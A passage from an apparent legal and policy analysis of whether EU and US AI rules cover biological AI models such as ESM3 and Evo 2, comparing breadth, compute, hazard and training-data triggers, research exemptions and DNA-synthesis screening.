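Supporters of this view could also accept that the weather model meets the definition. Hopkins argues that the tiers keep the burden proportionate, because only the most powerful models face the strict duties and academic research has its own exemption. A weather company would only have to complete the lower tier's paperwork. This would be bearable but would achieve little, and the lower tier would not require ESM3's provider to test for dangerous uses.

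Article 3(63) doesn't mention danger, so the Commission would have to classify ESM3 as general-purpose on grounds that apply equally to harmless models, such as those that forecast the weather. The most intuitive reason to treat biological models differently is that they could help someone start an epidemic. That risk also explains why Hopkins and Qureshi and colleagues chose biology.

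## The view that hazard should be the trigger whatever a model's breadth

A hazard-based trigger attaches duties to a model because of the harm it could enable, however many tasks it performs. Lawmakers who want to cover ESM3 because it might help someone start an epidemic could write that reason into the law. They would then not need to settle the dispute about whether ESM3 is general-purpose.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that shows upper-tier providers how to meet their duties, already puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at the core of systemic risk, as Qureshi and colleagues point out. The three US state laws on frontier models list the same kinds of weapon. Yet neither the EU's AI Act nor the state laws require anyone to check a model for these dangers unless it is general.

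Breadth is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a model dangerous. A model could predict from a virus's genome which mutations would let the virus escape people's existing immunity. It would fail every breadth test discussed so far because it performs a single task, but that task could be very valuable to someone planning an attack. A language model that drafts emails and explains school chemistry, meanwhile, can pass the Commission's criterion even if it can't provide anything that would help a weapons-maker.

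Other laws on dangerous goods apply because of the hazard, regardless of how many uses a product has. The EU, for example, restricts sales of concentrated hydrogen peroxide to the public because people can make explosives from it.

Defenders of the breadth rule can reply that nobody knows everything a broad model can do. That is a good reason to keep the rule, but lawmakers could also add hazard as a second trigger. Recognising a hazardous model before it has hurt anyone is a harder problem.

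### The executive order of October 2023

The main precedent is an executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that

- trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision;
- contains at least tens of billions of parameters;
- is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

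Examples of such tasks included making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards.

A model had to meet all these conditions, so the definition required both breadth and hazard. The hypothetical virus model would probably have failed the breadth condition, and also the size condition if it had only two billion parameters.

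The order's reporting rule gave more support to a hazard-based approach. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes the lower figure as a threshold for *foundation models* trained on such data, so a lawyer could have argued that some breadth was still necessary. In practice, though, whether a company had to report a large protein model depended on the number of operations used to train it.

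The US order covered protein models because they were trained on biological sequences. The Commission later used the same compute threshold in its own criterion, but protein models do not meet that criterion because they do not generate language.

The order required companies to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of adversarial tests. It didn't forbid or delay a release, and it made no exception for open weights.

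One protein model had passed the lower figure before Biden signed the order. xTrimoPGLM, from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A US reporting rule could do little about a Chinese developer. The largest version of ESM3 passed the figure in June 2024, followed by ESM C 6B in December.

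Pannu and colleagues note that models trained on genomes have passed the threshold too. The best-known example is Evo 2, whose larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, using about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller version has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion letters, which puts it almost exactly at the threshold. The reporting rule no longer existed when Evo 2's developers released it in February 2025, because President Trump had revoked the order on 20 January.

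The most common objection to a compute threshold for biology is that it misses small models. The government would have had to lower the threshold about 37-fold to cover ESM3-open. By the Commission's figures for A100 chips, a training run of that size takes about three and a half days on 64 chips. Many university groups could manage that, so a threshold that low would probably cover a lot of ordinary academic work.

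The wording also left gaps. A model that learns from three-dimensional protein shapes doesn't train primarily on sequences, and a model that designs toxic small molecules doesn't train on biological data. A developer whose training data was 60% DNA could also have added enough English text to bring that share below half, which would arguably have raised the model's threshold a thousandfold.

The threshold would also have covered harmless models, such as a large one trained only on wheat genomes. Under a reporting rule, a false alarm only requires the developer to fill out some forms and the government to read them. It would matter much more if crossing the threshold meant months of safety testing or a ban on publishing the weights.

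### Naming the dangerous fields

In April 2024 US senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework for extreme AI risks whose trigger named hazardous fields. It would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the model was either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

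The senators' alternative would avoid California's questions about broad data and general output for the 2 × 10^26 FLOP successor genome model in the earlier example, because a model for writing new DNA is fairly clearly a bioengineering tool. Its developer might call it software for *understanding* genes, but that description would be hard to maintain while selling the model to companies that engineer microbes.

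The framework would have missed the original genome model, at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, along with every version of ESM3 and Evo 2. It would also have treated a huge model for improving laundry enzymes as a bioengineering model, even if it could do little with viruses.

Before releasing a model, developers would have needed a licence, which would have followed an evaluation of the model's safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. The licence could have allowed open weights for a low-risk model and limited a riskier one to vetted customers. The enzyme company would have needed the evaluation but could still have published its model afterwards.

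In December 2024 the senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bill based on this work that would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

The order's threshold would have worked better with the framework's definition. Real biological models could reach the order's threshold, but its definition still required breadth. The senators' framework dropped the breadth requirement but kept a threshold that no known biological model had come near. A law covering models intended for bioengineering and trained with more than 10^23 FLOP would have included ESM3 large and Evo 2 whether or not they counted as general-purpose, though it would still have missed ESM3-open.

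### Changing the EU's rules

The quickest remedy in the EU is for the Commission to revise its guidelines, which it can do alone. Qureshi and colleagues suggest removing the language condition, writing an exemption from it, or adding a test for models that perform many distinct tasks within a specialised field.

All of these would loosen the breadth requirement without replacing it. Guidelines can't override Article 3(63), so the model that only predicts how a virus escapes immunity would still fall outside the definition. Removing the language condition would also cover any chess or weather model above 10^23 FLOP, unless it qualified for an exception. And a protein model that was covered would start in the lower tier, where providers have no duty to look for dangerous abilities.

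An amendment to Article 51 could go further by letting the Commission designate any model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII, whether or not the model is general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues consider this robust but expect a lengthy legislative process. The July 2026 amendment to the Act didn't include this change.

Lawmakers would have to change more than Article 51, because the definitions of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities, and the testing duties in Article 55, are also tied to general-purpose models. Otherwise, the Commission could designate a virus model and its provider might still have no duties to meet.

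Annex XIII would also need to change. Apart from its mention of biological sequences, it deals mostly with a model's size, general ability and reach, including its number of business and other users. A small virus model with forty users would score low on nearly all of these measures. Lawmakers could add a criterion about danger, such as whether the model would substantially help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

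The Commission would need enough evidence to designate a model before the provider had to test it. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their own ratings of how ESM3 could help an attacker are subjective and rely on the model's documentation. A company could challenge a designation based on such evidence, probably with some success. The Commission would therefore need the power to test specialised models itself, but its present power covers only general-purpose ones.

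Export controls are another possibility. The EU's dual-use regulation covers some biotechnology items but doesn't list the weights of biological models. Adding them would let governments examine transfers to buyers outside the EU. Qureshi and colleagues note that this would do little about a malicious user inside the Union. Export controls also suit private sales better than open releases, since the EU's control list generally exempts software already in the public domain.

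### The proposed Biotech Act

The European Commission's proposed *European Biotech Act*, published on 16 December 2025, contains the EU's closest approach to a hazard-based trigger. Most of the proposal concerns funding, clinical trials and manufacturing, but Articles 52 and 53 deal with AI models in biological applications.

Article 52 would create an Advisory Group on Biosecurity, with up to 25 independent experts, to monitor these models' capabilities and risks. If the group had reasonable grounds to suspect that a model outside the AI Act posed "biological systemic risk", it would have to alert the Commission and the member states. Half of its members could also issue an alert on their own initiative. If the AI Act already covered the model, the group would instead inform the scientific panel that advises the AI Office.

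The alert doesn't depend on breadth or compute, so both ESM3-open and the single-task virus model could trigger it. A model that designs nerve agents probably couldn't, because the articles concern biological applications.

An alert about a model would not automatically impose duties on its developer. Under Article 53, the Commission and the member states would have to take "appropriate measures" to control the risk, and the Commission could propose new rules on assessing and mitigating it. Articles 52 and 53 don't require a developer to test its model, notify anyone before release or hand over the weights. The experts would have to learn about a model from publications or contacts. They could test an open-weight model themselves, but only after its weights were available to everyone.

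The proposal's drafting also needs correction. Article 53 refers to alerts under Article 52(3)(d), but the alerts are in Article 52(4), and Article 52(3)(d) covers dialogue between scientists, industry and security bodies. The proposal also describes the models it covers by reference to the AI Act, which has no general definition of an AI model. A developer could argue that only general-purpose models fit that description, although this reading would leave Article 52(4) with almost no effect.

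The proposal's firm obligations fall on businesses that supply biological materials and equipment. A company that sells a listed product of concern would have to check the customer's identity and legitimate need, refuse suspicious orders and report them within 24 hours. Benchtop machines that make DNA would have to screen for dangerous sequences. Breaking these rules could cost a company up to 5% of its worldwide turnover.

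Screening has an advantage over regulating models, because an attacker with a downloaded model still has to turn a design into physical material. It is less reliable if the model produces a dangerous sequence unlike anything on the screening list, and it does not stop an attacker who already has the material.

The regulation is not yet law, and its articles on AI could still change a good deal. Health ministers held their first policy debate on it on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, but the position they adopted that day concerned only a companion directive. The Council of the European Union (2026) scheduled talks on the proposal's clinical-trial rules for 9 and 10 July.

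### Testing for named capabilities

A law could also name the dangerous abilities themselves. Pannu and colleagues recommend testing biological models before deployment, starting with abilities that could enable, speed up or simplify the creation of something transmissible enough to cause a human pandemic or a similar outbreak in animals or plants. The US government moved in this direction in May 2024, when its science policy office recommended oversight of computational models that could help design novel biological agents or more dangerous pandemic pathogens.

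Pannu and colleagues prefer rules based on a model's abilities to rules based on lists of pathogens. A list is clear, and it works well for controlling who can obtain a whole organism. But biologists now combine parts of different organisms, and a model might make an unlisted animal virus spread more easily between people. A rule based on the ability to increase transmissibility would cover that model, regardless of its size, but a rule based on a list would not.

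Their priorities would leave some dangerous models for later. Toxins can kill many people but don't spread from person to person, so a model that designs only toxins would rank below one that improves viruses. Testing models one at a time can also miss risks that arise when they are used together. Pannu and colleagues describe early signs that chatbots can help less experienced users operate specialised biological models, but note that the small studies so far hadn't measured the risk of such combinations.

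Testing requires rare expertise because a tester must understand both the model and the biology of disease. By early 2025, according to Pannu and colleagues, no outside group had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of such models, had promised to evaluate their systems before release, but neither the US nor the UK government had published a standard method for doing so.

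Experience with large language models suggests that a legal duty wouldn't solve this by itself. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that upper-tier providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so the AI Office has trouble comparing the results. A protein laboratory with twelve employees would start with far less experience of such testing than these companies.

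The tests can also be dangerous. To find out whether a model can design a more transmissible virus, a tester might have to ask it for one. If the model answers, the tester has a file that nobody should publish, and may have to make the virus to be sure that the design works. Testers can reduce the danger by using harmless viruses as stand-ins, but the results are less certain. Governments can do the most sensitive work in secret. In October 2024, a US national security memorandum directed the Defense Department to advance classified evaluations of the biological threats that advanced models could create or worsen.

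A capability trigger is also circular, because a developer can't know whether the law covers its model until somebody has tested it. Requiring every developer to test would extend the duty to thousands of harmless models, but the duty couldn't be limited to developers of dangerous models without knowing in advance who they were. To decide which models to test, lawmakers would need a sign of danger that is easier to check than capability. Compute is the usual candidate, though the training data may be a better one.

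### Looking at the training data

In 2024, some of the researchers behind the capability proposal argued in *Science* that governments should require evaluations of biological models trained with very large amounts of compute or on especially sensitive data. Under a data-based trigger, even a small model could need testing if it was trained on measurements of how mutations change a virus's ability to infect people.

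Such measurements are a sensible target because they are hard to replace. Public databases hold enormous numbers of sequences, but Pannu and colleagues identify a lack of functional data, which show what a sequence does, as a barrier to more capable models. A developer also knows what is in its own dataset, so it can tell whether the rule applies without running a dangerous test. If the rule applies, the developer would test the model itself or give it to a government laboratory.

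A rule based on training data would give developers a reason to filter that data. EvolutionaryScale voluntarily removed viral sequences from the training data of ESM3-open, and under such a rule it could have avoided an evaluation by doing so. However, the rule might not cover a model that learned enough from harmless proteins to design harmful ones, so it would work only if filtering also made models less dangerous.

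A hazard trigger would also reach people who modify open models. Someone who downloads a protein model and trains it further on a small set of virus data would use far too little compute to become a provider under the EU's guidelines, but the new data alone would trigger the duty. A university group would probably comply, but an attacker wouldn't report the training.

Someone would still have to decide which data are sensitive, and that brings back many of the problems with lists. Phages, for example, are viruses that infect bacteria, and doctors can use them to treat infections that resist antibiotics. *Submission to the public consultation for the European Biotech Act*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends that governments recognise phages and tools derived from them as dual-use technologies, since people could use them for good or harm. If phage data counted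 as sensitive, a data rule would cover many medical projects with little connection to pandemics.

Vaccine research is an even harder case. A model that predicts how influenza will escape immunity next winter could help scientists choose a better vaccine, but it would need much the same data as a model that helps an attacker design a strain that escapes immunity. The two could even be the same model. A data rule would correctly select it for testing, but the test would confirm an ability its developers had built on purpose, and a regulator would still have to decide who may have the weights.

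## The view that narrow scientific models should stay outside the rules

A hazard-based trigger would require a laboratory to test its influenza model before publishing it, even if the laboratory had built the model only to choose better vaccines. Opponents of such a trigger think scientists should be free to publish these models and governments should put their controls elsewhere. They would say the AI Act was right to leave narrow scientific models out.

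### Why scientists want the weights

Finding a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts many shapes in minutes, and its developers have published more than 200 million predictions free online. A group studying a disease that no company finds profitable can use such tools without a licence fee. If the group has the weights, it can also retrain the model on its own measurements and keep its unpublished sequences off a company's servers.

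Open weights also let other scientists check results. If a paper's findings come from a model, nobody can repeat the work without running the same model, and a company can change or withdraw an online service at any time. In May 2024 *Nature* published the paper on AlphaFold 3 without the program's code. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest that the structural biologists Stephanie Wankowicz and James Fraser helped write. Google DeepMind released the code that November and let academics request the weights for non-commercial use.

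Another argument concerns the burden on small research groups. In *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, Wernick and Meding (2025) of the University of Tübingen write that researchers "lack the time, budget and expertise" to meet the Act's obligations. They are writing about AI researchers in general, not biologists in particular. Major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish code and models alongside their papers, so an obligation that begins with publication affects a routine part of researchers' work. Wernick and Meding also point out that the Commission's impact assessment for the 2021 draft didn't examine the effect on academic research.

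Wernick and Meding would keep the Act but want the EU to confirm that researchers may publish their models, perhaps with a label saying that the release does not yet comply with the Act. They would also stop companies from using this route to avoid their own obligations.

The burden depends on the tier. A university that releases a general-purpose protein model under a qualifying open-source licence would have to produce only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, which might take a few days to write if the model was trained on public sequence databases. The upper tier requires adversarial testing and continuous risk assessment, which few academic groups could afford. The argument about compliance staff is therefore a strong objection to mandatory safety tests but a fairly weak one to the lower tier's paperwork.

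### Checking the DNA instead of the software

A protein designed on a computer can't poison anyone until someone makes it, and to do that a laboratory usually orders DNA that encodes it. The supplier can compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences. Many different DNA sequences encode the same protein, so good screening software also translates the order into amino acids before comparing it. If the software finds a match, the supplier can ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

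Screening DNA orders covers designs from any model, including models made public before a law passed and models from countries with no such law. It also covers designs made without AI. There are far fewer DNA suppliers than people with a computer that can run a small protein model, and a scientist who only needs predictions never goes through screening.

Many protein designers support this control. In voluntary commitments published in March 2024, they agreed to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow industry screening standards. However, EU law won't require suppliers to screen unless the proposed Biotech Act passes, so for now an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

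Screening software also has to keep up with the models. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that it had used open protein-design models to rewrite the sequences of toxins and other dangerous proteins while trying to preserve their function. Some of the programs that suppliers use missed many of the new versions. After updates, the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions the team judged most likely to work. The team didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed versions would have been harmful.

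Defenders of openness can fairly say that the researchers found the weakness because they had the models, and that suppliers could then repair most of it. But the result makes it harder to argue that screening can replace every check on models. DNA screening also can't stop someone from making a nerve agent that a chemical model designed, because chemists make nerve agents from other chemicals. Governments would have to control those chemicals instead.

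### The research exclusions in Article 2

The AI Act already exempts some scientific models for reasons unrelated to breadth. Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the current text, which contains two exclusions for research.

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development that take place before anyone places the model on the market or puts it into service. A laboratory can train a virus model and study it for years without any obligations under the Act. The exclusion ends when the laboratory releases the model, and it never covers testing in real-world conditions.

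The exclusion in Article 2(6) can last longer. It keeps models and systems built specifically for scientific research and development outside the Act, provided that this is also the "sole purpose" for which they are "put into service". The exclusion applies for as long as these conditions hold, but lawyers disagree about what the conditions mean.

The phrase "put into service" is awkward for models because the Act defines it only for AI systems, as supply for first use directly to a user or for the supplier's own use. Uploading weights is "placing on the market", which Article 2(6) doesn't mention. Wernick and Meding therefore think the exclusion covers use inside a research institution and direct supply to a collaborator, but perhaps not publication. A university could answer that Article 2(6) expressly names AI models, so lawmakers must have thought a model could qualify somehow.

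The phrase "sole purpose" causes more trouble. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reads the exclusion as covering only models that a developer builds specially for science and deploys for nothing else. Pistillo also cites Hacker and colleagues, who argued in 2023, before the EU adopted the final text, that a public release probably ends the exclusion because research is then unlikely to be the only purpose.

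artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25* offers some support for a wider reading, since it says that the Act should respect freedom of science and shouldn't undermine research. But it also separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which gets only the temporary protection of Article 2(8). In biology the two are hard to separate, because a model that helps explain a disease can often help design a drug for it.

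The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research. Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, for guidance. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up production or looking for applications as product-oriented. An open-weight release would fit the scientific category poorly, because the developer doesn't control how many copies exist or the conditions in which people use them.

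The EU's data protection law suggests a broader meaning of "scientific research". One of its recitals includes applied and privately funded work, so a drug company's early studies might qualify by analogy.

Recital 109 of the AI Act seems broader still, because it exempts people who "develop or use" models for scientific research from the obligations on general-purpose AI. However, Pistillo notes that a recital can't override an article, so a university could cite recital 109 in its defence but would be unwise to rely on it alone.

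According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a notice about the Commission's planned guidance, stakeholders have asked how both exclusions work in practice, especially in pre-clinical research and product development. Many protein models are used in this kind of work.

### "In the course of a commercial activity"

A university may have a better defence in the definition of release, which requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". Free supply can meet this definition, so not charging for a model isn't enough to place it outside the rules.

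Lawyers look to the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, for the meaning of "commercial activity". According to Wernick and Meding, authorities decide case by case, considering how regularly someone supplies products, what the products are like, and what the supplier intends. A non-profit organisation can act commercially if it operates in a business context, but a charity or hobbyist who supplies something occasionally usually doesn't.

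Wernick and Meding expect a broad interpretation of "commercial activity" that includes professional work in general. One of their reasons is that the Act lists public authorities as possible providers. This isn't very convincing, because a public authority can also become a provider by putting a system into service for its own use, which requires no commercial activity. If all professional work were commercial, the condition would exclude little except hobbies.

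The Commission also seems to read the Act more narrowly, since it left non-commercial research models out of the sample on which it based its compute threshold. It explains this in a footnote about choosing examples, which is not a ruling on universities, but a university's lawyers would cite it in the university's defence.

### Three releases

The exclusions matter only if a model is general-purpose, so the three cases below assume that the AI Office has accepted the argument about breadth within biology and treats each protein model as general-purpose.

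If a university trains a model to study how proteins evolve and posts the weights under a free licence, Article 2(8) exempts its work up to the upload. After that, the university can claim the Article 2(6) exemption because it built the model for science, but the free licence lets a drug company use the model for products. The university might reply that the exemption depends on its own purpose, not the drug company's. Its stronger defence is that it wasn't engaged in a commercial activity. A single free upload with a research paper probably falls outside the Act on that ground, though no court has decided the point.

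The defence gets weaker if the university releases a new version every few months, sells support to companies, or built the model with a drug firm that plans to use it. If several universities worked together, the European Commission would usually treat the coordinator as the provider, so one university might be responsible for all of them.

The university could also restrict the licence to research. Wernick and Meding similarly recommend publishing only the model and not a complete system, stating that its sole purpose is scientific research, and making users agree to that. A research-only licence would help the university qualify for the exclusion in Article 2(6), but it would also lose the university the open-source exemption. If the exclusion failed, the university would then owe the full documentation. Wernick and Meding admit that their advice doesn't fit general-purpose models well.

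In the second case, a company posts weights for non-commercial use only, as EvolutionaryScale originally did with ESM3-open. The restriction limits what users may do, but the company may still be acting commercially when it supplies the model. It may want to attract customers, recruit scientists or advertise a paid version. These are ordinary business reasons, and the supplier's intentions are relevant under the *Blue Guide*.

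Article 2(6) probably doesn't help the company much either. If the company also uses the model to develop its own drugs, scientific research isn't the model's sole purpose. A company whose research unit works like a university department would have a better claim. Without such a claim, the company would most likely have to meet the lower-tier duties, and its non-commercial licence would disqualify it from the open-source exemption.

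The third case is a company that sells access to a larger version through an online interface. This is plainly commercial, even though some of the customers may be scientists, because the company built the model to earn money and drug developers use it to make products. Hopkins reaches the same conclusion about ESM3 large. Article 2(8) protects the company only until launch. If the company also publishes a smaller model under a free licence, selling the larger one doesn't by itself end the smaller one's open-source exemption, because the European Commission allows developers to sell optional premium versions.

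The company might instead keep the larger model to itself and sell the proteins the model designs. The Act could still apply, because the Commission's guidelines treat internal use as placing on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others. A drug developer whose whole business depends on such a model could therefore have obligations under the Act without releasing the model.

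So under the Act's text, the university has a fair chance of staying outside the rules even if its model is general-purpose, but the company selling access must rely almost entirely on the model being too narrow to count as general-purpose.

### Whether the high-risk rules could apply

The rules for high-risk AI systems don't require generality, so in principle they could cover a narrow design tool. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to high-risk status. One covers systems with a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants. The other covers systems that fall under certain EU product laws, or are safety components of products that do, if the product needs assessment by an outside body.

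The list of product laws is exhaustive. It includes laws on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, but none on software for designing proteins. A genome model could still be high-risk as part of a diagnostic device for hospitals, but the same weights would not be high-risk in software for designing laundry enzymes.

The safety component category doesn't fit misuse either. In the Commission's draft, a safety component is a part that prevents or reduces danger, or one whose failure would put people or property at risk. A design tool that produces a toxin on request has done what the user wanted, so it hasn't failed. In July 2026 the European Union amended the definition to keep it from covering more systems than the risks justify.

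Both routes depend heavily on what the provider intends. The European Commission looks for evidence of intent in instructions, sales material and technical documents, and it distinguishes intended use from foreseeable misuse. It may treat a provider that advertises its tool as suitable for almost anything as intending the listed high-risk uses too. This could cover a biology company that carelessly promises "all medical applications", but it wouldn't cover weapons design, which isn't a listed use.

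The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but Article 7 of the Act limits it to the eight areas already listed. Covering protein design as such would therefore take an amendment by Parliament and the member states.

### After the download

The research exclusion depends on the maker's purpose. Suppose a university and a company release identical models that predict how a virus could escape immunity. The university's model might be exempt because it was built for science, while the company's wouldn't be because it was built for sale. An attacker could download either one and get the same help. The distinction makes sense as a way to spare academics paperwork, but it is unrelated to how dangerous the models are.

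REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, also relaxes its rules for scientific research, but it limits the quantity and requires controlled conditions, so the exemption itself reduces the chance that a substance will hurt outsiders. Article 2(6) of the AI Act contains no similar limit. Recital 25 says that researchers should follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but the Act doesn't require anyone to check this before an upload.

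Lawmakers could add such a limit for the most hazardous models. They might exempt a developer that shares the weights with identified laboratories but require a safety test before a public download. Other scientists could still check the results, although a small group without the right contacts might find it harder to get access. Wernick and Meding accept that a research disclaimer shouldn't help if a model poses obvious risks to health or safety.

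The exemption is also a problem for people who want the Act to cover biological models. Hopkins responds to the worry about stifling research partly by saying that the exemption protects academic work. A narrow exemption doesn't offer much reassurance to a university that publishes its weights, but one wide enough to reassure the university may also exclude some of the open models that Hopkins considers most accessible to attackers.

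Supporters of open science reply that a scientist who publishes a paper on how a virus spreads can't control what readers do with it either. Laboratory methods, textbooks and statistical software are open to everyone, and governments mostly regulate the dangerous steps that follow, through rules on pathogens and laboratory safety. If a paper and a model contain the same knowledge, it seems arbitrary to require a risk assessment only for the model.

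Governments have occasionally restricted papers too. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing experiments on a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets. It granted the licence, and *Science* published the paper. Scientific purpose therefore doesn't always exempt a publication, but the case was controversial because such interventions are rare.

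The comparison also works better for some models than for others. A paper reports a fixed set of results, and readers must work out how to apply them to a new problem. A model can suggest changes to a sequence that no paper has discussed, as often as the user likes. There is little reason to treat the model more strictly than the literature if those suggestions are mostly unreliable or already published. But a rule made for papers is a poor guide to releasing the weights if the model gives an attacker working designs that nobody has published.

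## Can the line between narrow and general be drawn?

The breadth tests in EU and US law work only if regulators can tell a general model from a narrow one. This is easy for chatbots and transcription software. For a protein model, the answer depends on what counts as one task, which none of these laws defines. Much of the disagreement about biological models is therefore about whether there is a non-arbitrary way to divide work into tasks.

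### Counting tasks

Suppose a biologist uses ESM3 to predict a protein's shape and then to design an enzyme. The biologist would probably say that the model did two tasks. An engineer could say that it did the same task twice, filling in missing parts of a protein, and both would be right.

Uuk and colleagues noticed that the definitions proposed by outside experts all relied on something like "distinct tasks". They assessed four ways to give the phrase a usable meaning: count the tasks, measure performance on them, measure how easily a system adapts to new ones, or look for abilities that emerge as systems grow. They wanted a method that was practical, worked for many kinds of AI and wouldn't soon go out of date.

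Counting tasks requires a list of them, and existing lists divide work very differently. O*NET, a US database of occupations, contains about 19,500 task statements but also groups work into 300 broader activities, such as analysing data or coaching. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks. Uuk and colleagues point out that O*NET lists "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks, though most people would combine them. They want tasks that overlap little and are neither too abstract nor too specific, but they don't explain how to find the right level.

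ESM3 shows how much the level of detail matters when counting a model's tasks. A user can supply one of its three main kinds of information (amino acids, shape or function) and ask for either of the other two, which makes six conversions. Counting each conversion separately for five kinds of protein (say enzymes, antibodies, hormones, fluorescent proteins and transport proteins) makes 30 tasks.

| How tasks are divided | What counts as a task | Number of tasks | At least ten? |
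|---|---|---|---|
| By the operation | Filling in missing parts of a protein | 1 | No |
| By the purpose | Predicting properties; designing proteins | 2 | No |
| By input and output | Amino acids to shape, shape to amino acids, and so on | 6 | No |
| By input, output and kind of protein | Amino acids to shape for enzymes, the same for antibodies, and so on | 30 | Yes |

The last column uses the threshold of ten that Moës suggested in 2022. Nothing about ESM3 changes between the rows.

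A chatbot can draft contracts, translate, write code and explain chemistry, so it performs more than ten tasks at every level of detail except the coarsest, where its only task is predicting the next token. At the finest level, even a chess program performs more than ten, if each opening counts as a separate task. A regulator would have to choose a level in between, where protein models are hardest to classify.

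### Performance, adaptability and emergence

One advantage of measuring performance is that developers already compare their systems on benchmarks. But Uuk and colleagues warn that many benchmarks go unused and that some measure the wrong thing. Someone would also have to decide what counts as satisfactory performance, and developers might misrepresent what their systems can do. Benchmarks have a more basic limitation for protein models. They can show that ESM3 predicts protein shapes well, but not whether designing an enzyme is a different task from predicting shapes.

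Testing for adaptability avoids some of the counting. A face-recognition program is useless without a picture of a face, while a general system can learn a new task from a few examples or some extra training. Uuk and colleagues like this approach because it also works for systems that handle images, video or robots. But it misses some systems without a fixed purpose because they can't adapt in this way. Protein models adapt easily to new tasks, but only those involving proteins.

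Emergence is the least useful of the four for a regulator. An ability that appears unexpectedly as a model grows is good evidence that nobody can confine the model to a fixed purpose. But developers can't reliably predict such abilities, and failing to find any doesn't prove a model is narrow.

Uuk and colleagues recommend treating a system as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any of the four approaches, although they think the approaches work best together. Under this rule, which the EU didn't adopt, protein models could count as general-purpose if a regulator found them adaptable enough, without any need to count their tasks.

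### Measuring abilities instead

On 14 October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published six studies by outside experts on how to apply Chapter V. One of them, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), proposes measuring the mental abilities that tasks require instead of listing the tasks. It is the most developed proposal for testing generality directly, though it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

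Burden and colleagues began with 14 abilities that earlier researchers had adapted from a leading theory of human intelligence. The 14 include navigation, planning and managing emotions. Burden and colleagues selected four they considered most relevant:

- attention and search, which means finding the relevant items in a stream of information;
- comprehension and compositional expression, which means understanding and producing ideas in language or another meaningful form;
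- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They acknowledge that a different selection could be defensible.

A procedure called ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) rates test questions by how much of each ability they demand. A riddle might require very little searching but a lot of logic. People write the scoring rules, and a language model applies them to more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. Human reviewers have checked the ratings.

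To score a model on logic, a tester groups the questions by how much logic they demand. At each level, the tester leaves out questions that demand more of some other ability, because the model might fail those for lack of that ability. The score is the level at which the model answers half the questions correctly. If it gets 80% right at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5, it scores 4.

Burden and colleagues want the levels to correspond to human ability, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question and one in 100,000 a level 5 question. Confirming level 5 directly would require testing about 100,000 people, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts. The result also depends on who takes the test, since the same questions would look easier if science graduates took it.

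### From four scores to one

A regulator still has to turn the scores into a yes or no. One option is to average them and set a cut-off. Suppose a model scores 4, 4, 4 and 1:

- The arithmetic mean is (4 + 4 + 4 + 1) ÷ 4 = 3.25.
- The geometric mean is the fourth root of 4 × 4 × 4 × 1, or about 2.83.
- The harmonic mean is 4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/1), or about 2.29.

With a cut-off of 3.0, this model is general-purpose by the arithmetic mean but not by the other two, which penalise a weak score more heavily. A definition could instead require a minimum score in a certain number of abilities, perhaps three out of four, and the example model would pass that test too.

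Burden and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and found that the type of average made little difference, because most of the models were about equally good at everything. They therefore consider the arithmetic mean reasonable. But they tested only language models. A scientific model with a little English might well have an uneven profile like the one above, and the choice of average could then decide its legal status.

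The cut-off mattered much more. Burden and colleagues illustrate the effect of values from 3.0 to 4.5 on the ADeLe scale, before any adjustment for human ability:

| Model | Mean score | Highest cut-off it passes (of 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5) |
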